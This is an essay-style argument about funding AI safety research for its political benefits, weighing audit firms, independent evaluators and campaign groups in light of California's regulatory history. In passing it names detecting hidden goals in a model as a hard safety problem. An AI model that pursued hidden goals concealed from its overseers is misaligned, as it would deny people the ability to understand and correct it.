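The best political argument for funding safety work is mainly that it lowers costs, and this argument does not require audit firms to become a powerful lobby. A cheap, published method reduces resistance to regulation in every country where developers can use it. Reliable tests let lawmakers write rules that a court or regulator can apply, and training evaluators addresses the objection that has repeatedly defeated audit requirements in California.

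A modest lobby could still be useful after public alarm about an incident fades. An auditor with a contract has a reason to read every amendment that would weaken the law, and even 80 well-informed people might notice a damaging clause that busy legislators would miss. Defending a law is also easier than passing one, as California's experience in 2010 suggests. If the political effort fails, the money will still have paid for safer models, unlike money spent on a failed advertising campaign.

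However, a donor who mainly wants regulation can support it more directly by funding campaign groups, legal drafting or research for legislators. Campaign groups produced results in California within two years, while an audit industry might take a decade to have an effect. Safety work also gives developers better products and a stronger argument against being regulated. Choosing research for its political value could make things worse by favouring the work that is easiest to certify over the hardest problems, such as detecting hidden goals in a model.

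The objections seem strong enough that political benefits shouldn't be the main reason to fund safety research, which is worth funding if it makes AI safer. But political benefits can reasonably influence which projects come first. Public money for evaluators who don't depend on developers looks more politically useful than money for a developer's private safety tools. Independent evaluators can report that a model is dangerous without losing the client that pays their staff, and lawmakers can write the evaluators' tests into a rule.
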